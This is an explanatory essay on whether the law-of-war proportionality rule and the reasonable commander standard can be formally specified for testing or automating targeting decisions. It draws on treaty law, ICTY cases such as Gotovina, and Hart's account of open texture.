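# Can Proportionality in War and the Reasonable Commander Standard Be Formally Specified?

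## What does the rule require, and what is a formal specification?

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Under its proportionality rule, an army may strike a military target even though civilians nearby will probably die, provided that the civilian harm it expects is not excessive compared with the military gain. Commanders apply the rule every day and nobody disputes that it exists, but people disagree about what each of its main terms means. Software now selects or proposes some targets, which raises the technical question of whether anyone can write the rule precisely enough for a machine to apply it, or for engineers to test a machine against it.

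### The rule for armies and the crime for courts

Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), prohibits any attack that may be expected to kill or injure civilians, damage civilian objects, or both, where that harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 applies the same test to those who plan or decide on an attack. They must not launch an attack that fails the test, and they must cancel or suspend one already under way if it becomes apparent that it fails the test. The rule is also customary law, so it binds all parties to any armed conflict, including a civil war, whether or not they have signed the treaty.

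The treaty text contains no number, ratio or unit of measurement. According to one expert at a 2016 meeting in Quebec, the delegates who drafted it kept the word "excessive" without much discussion. The expert said a Professor Kalshoven had suggested the word at the drafting conference, when states wanted something other than "proportionate". Laurent Gisel reports on the meeting, where about 20 military, government and academic experts went through the rule term by term, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*.

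The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, makes some breaches of the rule a war crime. Its test, in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), is stricter than the Protocol's. The accused must have launched the attack intentionally and known that it would cause the harm, whereas under the Protocol it is enough that the harm "may be expected". The harm must also be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The Statute lists this crime for international conflicts only; its list for civil wars has no equivalent. Gisel records that the experts in Quebec agreed that "clearly" belongs to criminal law and does not loosen the rule for armies. Some attacks are therefore unlawful without being crimes. Anyone who writes a formula has to choose whether it should identify all unlawful attacks or only war crimes, since a formula that used the Statute's wording would allow attacks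 that the Protocol forbids.

### A judgement made before the attack

"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to predictions. Commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a later reviewer has to judge them on that same information. About a dozen states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, made declarations to this effect when they ratified the Protocol.

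The result of an attack therefore does not settle whether it was lawful. Suppose a commander makes a proper search for information, expects no civilian deaths, and hits a building where a family was hiding in the cellar. The deaths alone do not make the attack unlawful. A commander who expects thirty deaths for a trivial gain and attacks anyway has broken the rule, even if by luck nobody dies. But ignorance is not a general excuse. None of the experts in Gisel's account contested that commanders must actively seek relevant information, and this duty continues up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

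A test should score an attack on what the attacker knew and expected beforehand, not on a count of the dead afterwards. The tester therefore needs a record of what the attacker knew and expected, and armed forces often classify that information.

The judgement comes even earlier with autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention after someone activates them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, places the assessment at the moment of activation. Because the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit or when, they must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make, throughout its area and period of operation, would be lawful.

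### Three steps, and a tank

The judgement has three parts. The attacker estimates the civilian harm, assesses the military advantage, and then decides whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

An enemy tank stands beside an occupied apartment block. The attacker estimates that destroying the tank will kill 3 civilians, with a range of 1 to 8. Two versions of this case have the same street, bomb and residents. In the first, the tank is there to support an assault that is about to begin. In the second, it has broken down and its crew has abandoned it.

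**Estimating civilian harm** is mostly physics. Engineers know roughly how far blast and fragments from a given bomb will carry and what they do to a concrete wall. The calculation also needs the number of people at home, which physics does not supply and which changes with the hour. It leaves out indirect harm, which the law counts if it is reasonably foreseeable. One expert in Quebec described a hospital that loses its mains power in an attack. The commander knows that it has generators and a week's fuel, but not whether more fuel will arrive. Some harm is foreseeable, but nobody can put a good number on it. Gisel notes a warning from the meeting that the apparent scientific precision of collateral damage estimates does not entitle anyone to disregard harm that they cannot measure. If a water main runs under the tank, 3 may be a sound estimate of deaths from the blast but leave out other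 civilian harm.

**Assessing military advantage** depends mostly on the military situation rather than on physics. A weapons engineer can say how likely the bomb is to destroy the tank, but the value of destroying it depends on what the enemy intends to do with it and on the state of the fighting. The words "concrete and direct" exclude speculative or distant gains, and it is generally agreed that lowering the population's morale does not count. The ICRC observes that the advantage of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military context.

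Lawyers also disagree about how much of the fighting to take into account. Ten states declared on ratifying the Protocol that they would look at the advantage from an attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. The usual example is the Allied bombing around the Pas de Calais in 1944, whose main purpose was to make the Germans expect the landing there and not in Normandy. Each raid gained little by itself, but together with the landing the raids gained a great deal. However, the more of the fighting is taken into account, the less the words "concrete and direct" restrict what counts as an advantage.

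**Deciding whether the harm is excessive** is a value judgement rather than a physics problem, and the law measures it by what a reasonable commander would have concluded. An Israeli military manual that Gisel quotes states that "there is no set formula" and calls it a question of degree. Other manuals give examples, mostly easy ones. For instance, it is disproportionate to bombard a village because it contains a single sniper, but not to bomb an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field. The tank case, like most real cases, falls somewhere between these.

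### Two neighbouring duties

Proportionality applies only if the target is lawful. The principle of distinction settles that first, by requiring attackers to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52 of the ICRC text, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The apartment block is not a military objective, so attackers may not target it, however few people are inside.

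The tank is certainly a military objective while it supports an assault, but it may not be one once it is abandoned. The ICRC counts tanks among the objects that are military by their nature, and it regards the contribution of such objects as relatively stable. It also holds that an object is not a military objective, and that attacking it is prohibited, if its destruction no longer offers a definite advantage. If the abandoned tank is scrap, the attack is ruled out at this first stage and the question of proportionality never arises. If the enemy could tow the tank away and repair it, destroying it offers a small but definite advantage, which the attacker has to weigh against the 3 expected deaths.

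The other neighbour is the duty to take precautions. Under Article 57 attackers must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- choose, among several targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least.

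"Feasible" here means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An attack can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful because a smaller bomb, or a strike two hours later, would have achieved the same result and spared the residents. A machine that checked only proportionality would therefore miss some unlawful attacks. In the tank example, there may be no time to wait if the assault is about to begin. But if the tank has broken down, waiting may barely disadvantage the attacker, and killing anyone becomes hard to justify.

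### What a formal specification is

A formal specification is a condition stated so exactly that a computer can decide from recorded data whether it holds, with no further judgement. The rule "Never fire outside this area" is easy to specify. Engineers define the area A by the map coordinates of its corners, and the weapon logs the point of impact *pᵢ* of each shot *i*. The condition is that every *pᵢ* lies inside A, which a few lines of code can check.

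Even here, the English sentence leaves open whether it concerns the point of aim or the point of impact, whether fragments that fly over the line count, and how to handle a position sensor that can be off by five metres. Writing the condition formally means settling these questions beforehand. Reasonable people might settle them differently, but two computers applying the same formal condition to the same log will always give the same answer.

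Automated testing depends on this. A simulator runs the weapon's software through thousands of situations, and a second program checks each log against the condition. If the condition also gives a margin, such as the distance from each impact to the boundary, the second program can steer the search towards the situations that come closest to a breach. Engineers call this search falsification, because it aims to find a run in which the condition is false.

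If the condition is instead "never launch a disproportionate attack", the simulator still produces ten thousand logs, many with civilian deaths. The checking program cannot mark any log as a failure, because nobody has specified which combinations of harm and advantage are excessive. Without identified failures, we cannot calculate a failure rate or guide the search towards failures.

States disagree about whether engineers could fill this gap. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two camps in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The first, for which it cites papers by the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Australia, sees the problem as ultimately technical. In its view, designers could give a weapon measurable indicators and a decision method, and how far that would work depends on how complicated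 the target and its surroundings are. The second, which includes Switzerland, holds that judgements of advantage and excessiveness depend on context and values and cannot be reduced to algorithms, however good the technology becomes. Both expect the weapon's user to foresee whether its effects would be unlawful.

### What a computer could record about the tank

| Fact | Assault version | Abandoned version | Can a computer record it? |
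|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the tank and distance to the block | Same | Same | Yes, from sensors and maps |
| Type of bomb and time of the strike | Same | Same | Yes |
| Estimated civilian deaths | 3 (1 to 8) | 3 (1 to 8) | Yes, once someone has made the estimate |
| Engine heat and movement | Possibly none | None | Yes, but a crew lying in wait also switches off its engine |
| What the enemy intends to do with the tank | Use it in an assault | Nothing, or recover it later | No, only signs from which someone infers it |
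| What destroying it is worth | A great deal | Little | No |
| Whether 3 expected deaths are excessive | For judgement | For judgement | No |

The first four rows could be identical in the two versions. A condition that uses only those rows must then give both versions the same answer, even though the advantage, which is one of the two things the rule compares, is large in one version and small in the other.

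Adding a field to the record, such as "supports imminent assault: yes or no", for an intelligence officer to fill in would let the computer tell the two tanks apart. The computer could also check that the officer had filled in the field and apply whatever condition its designers attached to a "yes", but it could not check whether the officer's answer was correct.

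## Who is the reasonable commander?

Additional Protocol I forbids excessive harm but does not mention a reasonable commander. The standard comes from lawyers who had to decide whether particular officers had committed crimes, and many lawyers now also apply it to the rule that binds armies. The main authorities for it date from 2000 to 2006, and they do not all give the commander the same role.

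### Where the standard comes from

In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia during the war in Kosovo. They flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY, was a United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, and a committee advised its prosecutor on whether the bombing called for a criminal investigation. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), the committee wrote that the problem with proportionality was not whether the principle existed but what it meant. It listed four questions that stay open even after someone has decided to apply the rule:

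- what relative values to give to military advantage and to civilian harm;
- what to include in the totals;
- over what time and area to measure;
- how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces in order to spare civilians.

The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to choose the same relative values. Commanders with different training, combat experience or national military histories would not always agree either. It suggested that the values should be those of the "reasonable military commander". There would be room for argument in close cases, but in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

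The committee was looking for an exchange rate, meaning a number for how much civilian harm a given military advantage may justify. It named the person who should set the rate but did not specify the rate. Its suggestion was only advice to the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte. The committee recommended against an investigation, and Amnesty International recorded that Del Ponte accepted this in June 2000, so the case never reached the tribunal's judges.

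Those judges used their own wording in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), referring to a "person" rather than a commander. Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and the prosecution accused him of a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. The trial chamber held that an attack was disproportionate if "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the available information reasonably, could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties.

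Proportionality was a side issue in the case, because the charge was that Galić had attacked civilians deliberately. The judges discussed the rule partly because a seemingly disproportionate attack can be evidence that civilians were the real target. They applied it to one incident, in which shells hit off-duty soldiers among a crowd of 200 civilians. Gisel reports that they considered the expected harm clearly excessive, although they did not know how many soldiers were there. Other judges of the tribunal later treated the incident as indiscriminate fire.

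The third authority is the Israeli Supreme Court's Targeted Killings judgment, *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (2006). The petitioners had asked the court to stop the army's policy of killing suspected militants. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, treated the decision to carry out a strike as a professional military one, so the court asks only whether a reasonable military commander could have made it. But he held that whether the benefit of the strike is commensurate with the harm to innocent civilians is a legal question, on which judges are the experts. In a case about Israel's separation fence, he likewise left it to the commander to decide whether the fence runs over the hills or across the plain, and to the court to decide whether the harm to local residents is proportional.

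Barak gives the commander a smaller role than the NATO committee did. The committee would let the reasonable commander decide how many residents' deaths destroying the tank would justify. Barak would let the commander decide how useful it is to destroy the tank, but would have judges check whether that gain justifies three deaths. He also wrote that "proportionality is not a precise criterion" and that several decisions may satisfy it. The court checks that a decision falls within this range, and the government and army choose within it.

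### What is fixed and what depends on the person

The objective part of the standard is reasonableness, so commanders cannot defend an attack merely by showing that they sincerely thought the deaths acceptable. Some lawyers would put more weight on sincerity. Gisel mentions a rival test, from a military manual, based on the "honest judgement of a responsible commander". But an honest officer who ignored an important report would still fail to meet the standard as worded in *Galić*.

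Other parts of the standard depend on who made the decision and when.

The commander's **information** can change the answer even when the facts on the street are the same. Suppose the tank has broken down and its crew has left, but every report available to the commander indicates an imminent assault. If the commander has properly searched for information, a reviewer has to assess the strike as if the assault were coming. Now suppose a drone filmed the crew walking away an hour earlier, and the footage reached the commander's headquarters. A reasonable person would have used it, so the commander must justify the three expected deaths by the small gain from destroying an abandoned tank.

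**Position** matters because senior officers usually have more military intelligence, more staff and better access to lawyers. A decision that is reasonable for a lieutenant may be unreasonable for a general. However, an army cannot escape the rule by leaving hard decisions to inexperienced people. The experts at a 2016 meeting described by Gisel thought that an army would remain responsible if it put an officer in a situation beyond their expertise and a violation resulted. Whether the officer is criminally guilty is a separate question.

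How much anyone can find out depends on how much time they have. Staff who plan an attack for days can study the building and its residents, but soldiers in an ambushed vehicle may be shot if they raise their heads to look for civilians. The experts agreed that the rule still applies to soldiers under fire, but said that such soldiers typically have neither the information nor the opportunity to weigh advantage against harm.

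The same experts disagreed about whether the resulting standard is objective. One considered it inherently subjective, since a particular person has to make the decision. Another replied that although human decisions always have a subjective side, the law aims at decisions based on objective criteria and cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation. Some suggested separating the question a criminal court has to ask, about one officer's state of mind, from the question of whether an army has broken the rule, which depends less on any individual.

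One argument against letting the standard vary with an army's own culture is that an army that had always taken great care of civilians would then face a stricter legal test than one that had always disregarded them.

### A range of acceptable answers

The reasonable commander standard rules out some decisions but can allow more than one. Two competent officers might study the same intelligence about the tank, and one might approve the strike while the other refuses. Their disagreement does not imply that either is unreasonable.

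Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the assault version the most cautious reasonable commander would accept up to 2 expected civilian deaths and the most permissive would accept up to 10. All reasonable commanders would approve if the estimate were 1 and refuse if it were 20, but at the actual estimate of 3, some would approve and others would refuse. The authorities give no real figures for these limits. Barak's own example uses two cases that differ widely in civilian harm. Soldiers may shoot at a sniper on a balcony even if a neighbour is hurt, but they may not bomb the house from the air and hit dozens of residents and passers-by.

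The experts in Quebec discussed a case that falls in between. An attack is expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, and two junior commanders. It would also kill around 15 civilians, destroy the house they are in and damage a nearby school. The expert who presented the case felt there was no straight answer. According to Gisel, one participant wondered whether this showed that the legal standard is imprecise, but most thought the law could work while leaving commanders a margin. Several said commanders share an understanding of the outer limit, even when they disagree about cases within it.

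That is an assumption about how officers think, and some participants at the meeting also reported evidence against it. They had put the same hypothetical case to different armed forces and received radically different answers. If the outer limits differ as well, there may be no common range to write down. Experiments on how officers judge such cases test this more directly than experts' recollections do.

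There is another difficulty for anyone who wants to turn the standard into a formula, which is that the authorities word it in opposite directions. Read literally, the test in *Galić* makes an attack unlawful if a reasonable person *could* have expected excessive casualties. On that reading one reasonable objector is enough. Under Barak's margin, the attack is unlawful only if it lies outside everything that the law allows, so one reasonable supporter may be enough to save it. Let *R* be the set of reasonable decision-makers. The two conditions are then:

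- **literal *Galić* test:** the attack is unlawful if at least one member of *R* would judge the expected harm excessive;
- **margin test:** the attack is unlawful only if every member of *R* would judge it excessive.

The literal test and the margin test agree about the estimates of 1 and 20 in the invented example, but at 3 the literal test forbids the strike on the tank and the margin test allows it. The judges in *Galić* may not have meant "could" so literally. Lawyers can leave the choice between the tests open until a case depends on it, but a programmer has to pick one before the software will run.

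### Gotovina and the 200-metre figure

Judges at the same tribunal once did use a number to decide whether attacks were lawful. In August 1995 the Croatian army launched Operation Storm to take the Krajina, a region of Croatia then held by Serbs. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation. Croatian artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac, which contained military targets and civilians. The trial chamber had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at the military targets or at the towns as a whole.

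It did so mainly by measuring distances. If a shell landed within 200 metres of a target the judges considered legitimate, they accepted that the gunners had aimed at that target. They treated every impact further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. A computer could apply this condition, given the coordinates of the impacts and the targets. The chamber convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. Mladen Markač, who had commanded the special police, received 18 years.

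The judges had heard three witnesses on how accurate the weapons were. The ICTY's appeal judgment of 2012 sets out their evidence:

| Witness | Weapon | Error described |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | 155 mm shell fired from 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal factors, plus 18 to 60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, a Croatian artillery chief | 130 mm gun firing from 26 km | About 70 to 75 m in distance |
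| Leslie, a UN officer with artillery experience | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | Landing within 400 m of the target is acceptable for a first shot |

None of them had suggested 200 metres, and the trial chamber did not explain how it had reached that figure. It had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear whether he had taken factors such as wind into account, but it had made no findings about those factors itself. It also applied one figure to all four towns, although the guns had fired from distances that differed by up to eight kilometres and Konings had testified that errors grow with distance. It applied the same figure to the rocket launchers, which were less accurate than the guns.

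All five appeal judges agreed that the trial chamber had derived the figure wrongly, as presiding judge Theodor Meron said in the ICTY's oral summary, but they split three to two over what followed. The majority regarded the distance test as the "cornerstone" of the impact analysis. Without it, they could not rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. In Knin, some shells might also have been meant for moving military vehicles. The majority found the other evidence too ambiguous to prove unlawful shelling and reversed all the convictions.

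Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. Agius accused the majority of an "overly compartmentalised and narrow view" of the evidence, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials. Pocar objected that the majority had rejected one standard without stating another. The SENSE Center, which keeps an archive on the tribunal, quotes him asking whether the correct figure was 400 metres, 100 metres or 0.

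Pocar's question mattered to the outcome. Gotovina's lawyers said that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre limit, and the prosecution did not rebut this. The prosecution argued instead that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any legitimate target, an unreasonable error for any of the weapons. In *Do Overturned Convictions Undermine Hague Tribunal?*, the law professor Jens Ohlin says the trial judges made a "mistake" by being so specific, because it exposed them to criticism on appeal.

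The appeal judges objected to the 200-metre figure because it had no basis in the evidence. They took no position on whether weapons with a particular range of error would be lawful, so their ruling does not show that courts reject numbers in general. The figure mainly concerned indiscriminate shelling. It was an estimate of how far a shell can stray from its target, which is a matter of physics. Given the distance, weapon and weather, experts could probably have worked out a defensible figure for each town, and these would have differed, but more artillery data would not show how many civilian deaths a military target is worth.

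Only a small part of the case was about proportionality. The trial chamber found that shelling places where the Krajina Serb leader Milan Martić might be, including his apartment, was disproportionate because it created a significant risk of many civilian casualties and had little chance of hitting him, though it could have disrupted his ability to move, communicate and command. The appeal majority gave this finding little weight. They said that Martić was a lawful target and that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the comparative military advantage. They also objected that the trial judges had made no findings on the resulting casualties, which is an odd objection if the rule concerns the casualties that the attackers expected. They did not decide whether the attack was disproportionate.

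Gisel reports that the issue came up again in 2017, when the appeal judges in another case faulted a trial chamber for calling the shelling of Eastern Mostar excessive without first determining the military advantage.

### Does the standard defer too much to soldiers?

The proportionality rule exists to restrain armies, so it seems strange to judge compliance by an army officer's opinion. The NATO committee said that a human rights lawyer and a combat commander would probably weigh civilian lives differently, but it still chose the commander as the standard. Gisel records that the German lawyer Michael Bothe objected to this in 2001 as unsatisfactory, at least unless the commander was defined "in more civilian terms". At the meeting in Quebec, one expert proposed dropping the words "military commander" from the rule for armies and keeping only reasonableness.

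Several others defended the words because they thought reasonableness should be assessed from the perspective of the person who decides on an attack, who normally has military training and experience. The Protocol also makes commanders responsible for ensuring that their subordinates respect the law.

*An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, offers a more practical defence. It argues that outsiders find it hard to identify and measure the advantage a commander anticipated, and gives the example of an enemy tank on a hilltop next to civilian homes. If the tank is holding up an attack by a battalion of about 1,000 soldiers, destroying it offers a high advantage. If the same battalion is defending a town from hidden positions spread over a wide area, a single approaching tank threatens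 it less. A strike that causes the same civilian harm might therefore be proportionate when the battalion is attacking and disproportionate when it is defending.

This is a good reason to listen to commanders about military advantage, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how many civilian lives that advantage is worth. Knowing the enemy's plans helps an officer predict what will happen if the tank survives, but gives no special insight into the value of the people next door. Barak's division of labour fits this argument better than the NATO committee's, although his margin still leaves the army some choice about the final balance.

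Reviewers may have to defer to commanders even when they would rather not. The ICTY committee on the NATO bombing relied exclusively on documents, most of them public, and did not travel to Yugoslavia, so it could not easily check what the commanders had known. Some of the experts in Quebec wanted states to publish their targeting records after a war so that outsiders could see how commanders had interpreted "excessive". Others feared that future enemies would exploit the records.

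### What a formula would have to contain

The 200-metre test depended only on where each shell had landed and where the targets were. The reasonable commander test also depends on facts about a person, since the same strike on the same tank can be lawful for a commander who had no way of knowing that the crew had left and unlawful for one who had the drone footage. A formal specification would therefore have to take as input the decision-maker's position, the time available and the information within reach. A computer could record much of this, including which reports reached a headquarters and when, but it is harder to record what a reasonable officer would have concluded from them.

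The main obstacle is the final step, deciding whether a reasonable commander could have judged the harm acceptable once all the facts are in. This commander is imaginary, so a computer cannot get the verdict from a sensor or a database. A computer could check a rule such as "no more than 5 expected deaths for a tank", but someone would first have to show that reasonable commanders set the limit at 5. The trial chamber in *Gotovina* could not show where its 200 metres came from, even though its subject was much easier to measure.

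The range of acceptable answers makes the task a little easier, because a machine would not have to copy any particular commander. Under the margin test, all its decisions would only have to stay inside the outer limit. A tester could then fail a simulated strike that no reasonable commander would have approved, such as bombing a house full of people to kill one sniper. To judge the tank case, with its three expected deaths, the tester would need to know where the limit lies and whether the standard applies to the weapon or to its user, who may have different information.

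## Can the conditions for a lawful attack be listed in advance?

Officers and lawyers who cannot agree on where the limit lies might still try to list every kind of attack they can think of, note which facts make the expected harm excessive, and give the list to a programmer. The usual objection is that nobody could finish the list, because some future attack will have a feature that the people writing it did not consider. Philosophers call this property of words and rules open texture. Friedrich Waismann described it in 1945 for words such as "cat" and "gold", and H. L. A. Hart applied it to law.

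### Cats, gold and vehicles in the park

Waismann was arguing against a crude form of verificationism, roughly the view that a statement means whatever observations would prove it true. To check the statement that there is a cat next door, you could go and look, stroke the animal and hear it purr. But suppose it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define open texture more exactly, saying that a word is open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether the word applies.

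Waismann thought the same of gold, even though scientists could identify it by its spectrum. A metal might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. Scientists could amend the definition, but the new one would leave other possibilities open. Many philosophers would reply that science does fix what counts as gold, for example by atomic number. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on that, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for things that people make, such as cars and houses. Tanks and power stations are also things that people make.

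Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, applied a similar idea to legal rules. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. In the penumbra, someone has to decide whether the word applies, and cannot deduce the answer from the rule.

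Hart went further in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles from the park chose peace and quiet over cars, but they never considered a child with an electric toy car. The meaning of "vehicle" cannot settle that case, so someone has to make a new choice between peace and quiet and the child's enjoyment.

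In the same chapter, Hart explains why the law controls some conduct with firm rules and other conduct with standards such as "reasonable care". A firm rule works where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the others. Hart's example is killing, where the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Reasonable care has to be a standard because the interests people must sacrifice to prevent harm vary too much from case to case. In the law of war, the ban on aiming at civilians resembles the rule against killing, while the proportionality rule resembles reasonable care, since the harm it tolerates depends on what the attacker gains.

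Applying a rule can be questionable even in a core case. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) recounts a reply to Hart by Lon Fuller, who imagined patriots mounting a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but enforcing the ban against a monument would be odd.

### Adding one fact to the tank

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, but later writers often use "open texture" more broadly. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, apply it to any concept whose conditions the law does not state precisely and leaves to the courts. This broader use covers at least four difficulties, and a programmer would handle each differently.

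Suppose the list has two agreed entries for a tank beside an apartment block, where a strike is expected to kill 3 civilians. The strike is lawful if the tank is supporting an imminent assault and unlawful if its crew has abandoned it.

If the assault is due in 36 hours, it is unclear whether it counts as imminent. An assault in ten minutes is imminent and one next month is not, but the word has no sharp boundary in between. This is vagueness, and the rule's drafters can remove it by drawing a line, for example at 24 hours. Such a line is somewhat arbitrary, since the strike would become unlawful if the enemy put the assault off from the 24th hour to the 25th, but it settles whether an assault is imminent. In Waismann's words, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

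As an example of open texture, suppose the crew has left the tank but can still drive it and fire its gun by remote control. Is it abandoned? The authors assumed that a tank with nobody inside cannot fight, so they never had to say whether "abandoned" meant that the crew had left or that the tank was out of action. Shapiro and Roberts quote a similar example about the word "mother", which people could use without trouble until medicine allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. The authors can add a line about remote control once they have thought of it, but they can't do the same for cases they haven't thought of.

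Context-dependence means that the weight of one fact depends on other facts. Suppose the enemy moves its route of advance to the far bank of a river, where this tank cannot follow. The attack still carries 3 expected deaths, but destroying the tank is now worth much less. Or suppose the blast will cut a power line. This adds little to the harm if the line serves only a few flats, but it could be the largest part of the harm if a hospital relies on the line, depending on how long the hospital's generators can run.

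A program that gave each fact a fixed number of points and added them up would get such cases wrong. It would have to score combinations of facts instead, and 20 yes-or-no facts have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer can easily store a table of that size, but somebody has to choose the 20 facts and supply a verdict for each combination.

The fourth difficulty is defeasibility, which means that one more fact can overturn a conclusion that was sound without it. Ordinary deductive logic does not behave like this. If a conclusion *C* follows from a set of premises *P*, it still follows after we add any further premise *q*:

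if *P* ⊢ *C*, then *P* ∪ {*q*} ⊢ *C*

Suppose the enemy commander agrees to surrender the town at noon and calls off the assault. The strike was lawful a minute earlier, but now it would kill three people for almost no military advantage. If an intercepted order then reveals that the surrender is a trick, the strike is lawful again. Surrender is a clear and familiar event. The philosopher Richard Holton describes a defeasible rule as one that we can make exceptions to without rejecting it, whereas a single exception refutes a universal statement. Hart took the same view of promises. Breaking a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill does not show that there is no rule about keeping promises.

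Programmers have tools for all of these except open texture. They can draw lines, tabulate combinations and write exceptions if they know which facts could matter. Hart said that legislators could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all the ways they could combine. We do not live in that world, so rules have open texture, and nobody can know whether a table of combinations or a set of exceptions is complete.

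### Reasoning about the whole situation

In *LAWS and the Law*, Kevin Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, applies considerations like these to weapons. He is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that armed robots would be worth building if they followed the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman accepts that this would be a good moral reason to build them, and examines how capable such a machine would have to be.

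One obstacle to listing the conditions in advance is that laws vary widely in how specific they are. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, such as an instruction to a computer to write a 0 when it reads a 1. Others, such as a rule to treat people with respect, cover countless situations without describing any of them. The laws of war range between these extremes, and some forbid actions while others permit them.

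Conditions are also hard to list in advance because the meaning of "reasonable" can shift. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that this rule could be very strict or very lax, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. He cites psychological research in which people's everyday use of "reasonable" follows social norms and context. If norms differ between communities, the content of the rule may differ too.

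Schieman calls his third obstacle the global reasoning problem. Soldiers rarely apply one rule at a time, and sometimes cannot understand a rule without knowing others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that from the wording. Markings such as the red cross identify medical vehicles as prohibited targets. Schieman also describes rules of engagement (the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force) that allowed attacks on vehicles without these markings, because fighters had often used such vehicles to recover weapons. The orders allowed these attacks even when the vehicles seemed to be giving medical care, although the purpose of protecting medical vehicles is to help the wounded.

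If an unmarked van stops beside the broken-down tank and men load something into the van, they could be rescuing a wounded crewman or salvaging ammunition. To judge a strike at that moment, the commander needs to apply the rules on the wounded, military objectives and proportionality, and also guess what the men are doing.

Schieman's argument shows that compliance is difficult, not that it is impossible, and he says himself that whether the obstacles can be overcome is an empirical question. He also takes seriously the objection that a weapon need not understand the law if its behaviour happens to comply with it, as the behaviour of a machine trained on examples might. He answers that such a machine might learn that it should not target civilians other things being equal, whereas the law forbids this absolutely, and that nobody could be confident from the outside which rule it had learned.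 He also objects that learning systems cope badly with unfamiliar cases, but this is less true of today's systems than of those at the time. The worry about confidence still applies, especially to testers, who can try only some of the situations the weapon might meet.

### What programmers have already encoded

Hart argues that every legal rule has an open texture, and computers routinely apply legal rules. So open texture alone cannot explain why proportionality would be especially hard to program.

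*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how researchers at Imperial College London, in 1983, translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a form of logic that a computer can run. Under one of their rules, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there at the time. The researchers had to fill some gaps themselves. For example, the Act gives citizenship to abandoned newborns unless someone shows that they do not qualify, but it does not specify when their citizenship begins, so the researchers chose the day the baby was found.

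The Act also contains phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program left these phrases undefined. It treated the condition as met and gave a qualified answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

Larger systems have followed. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how the French tax authority is moving its income tax calculation to software with a formally defined meaning. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, report that Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, helped find an error in the official software for French family benefits. Experienced coders working by hand manage only four or five pages a day, according to anecdotal figures in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which explores whether language models could help.

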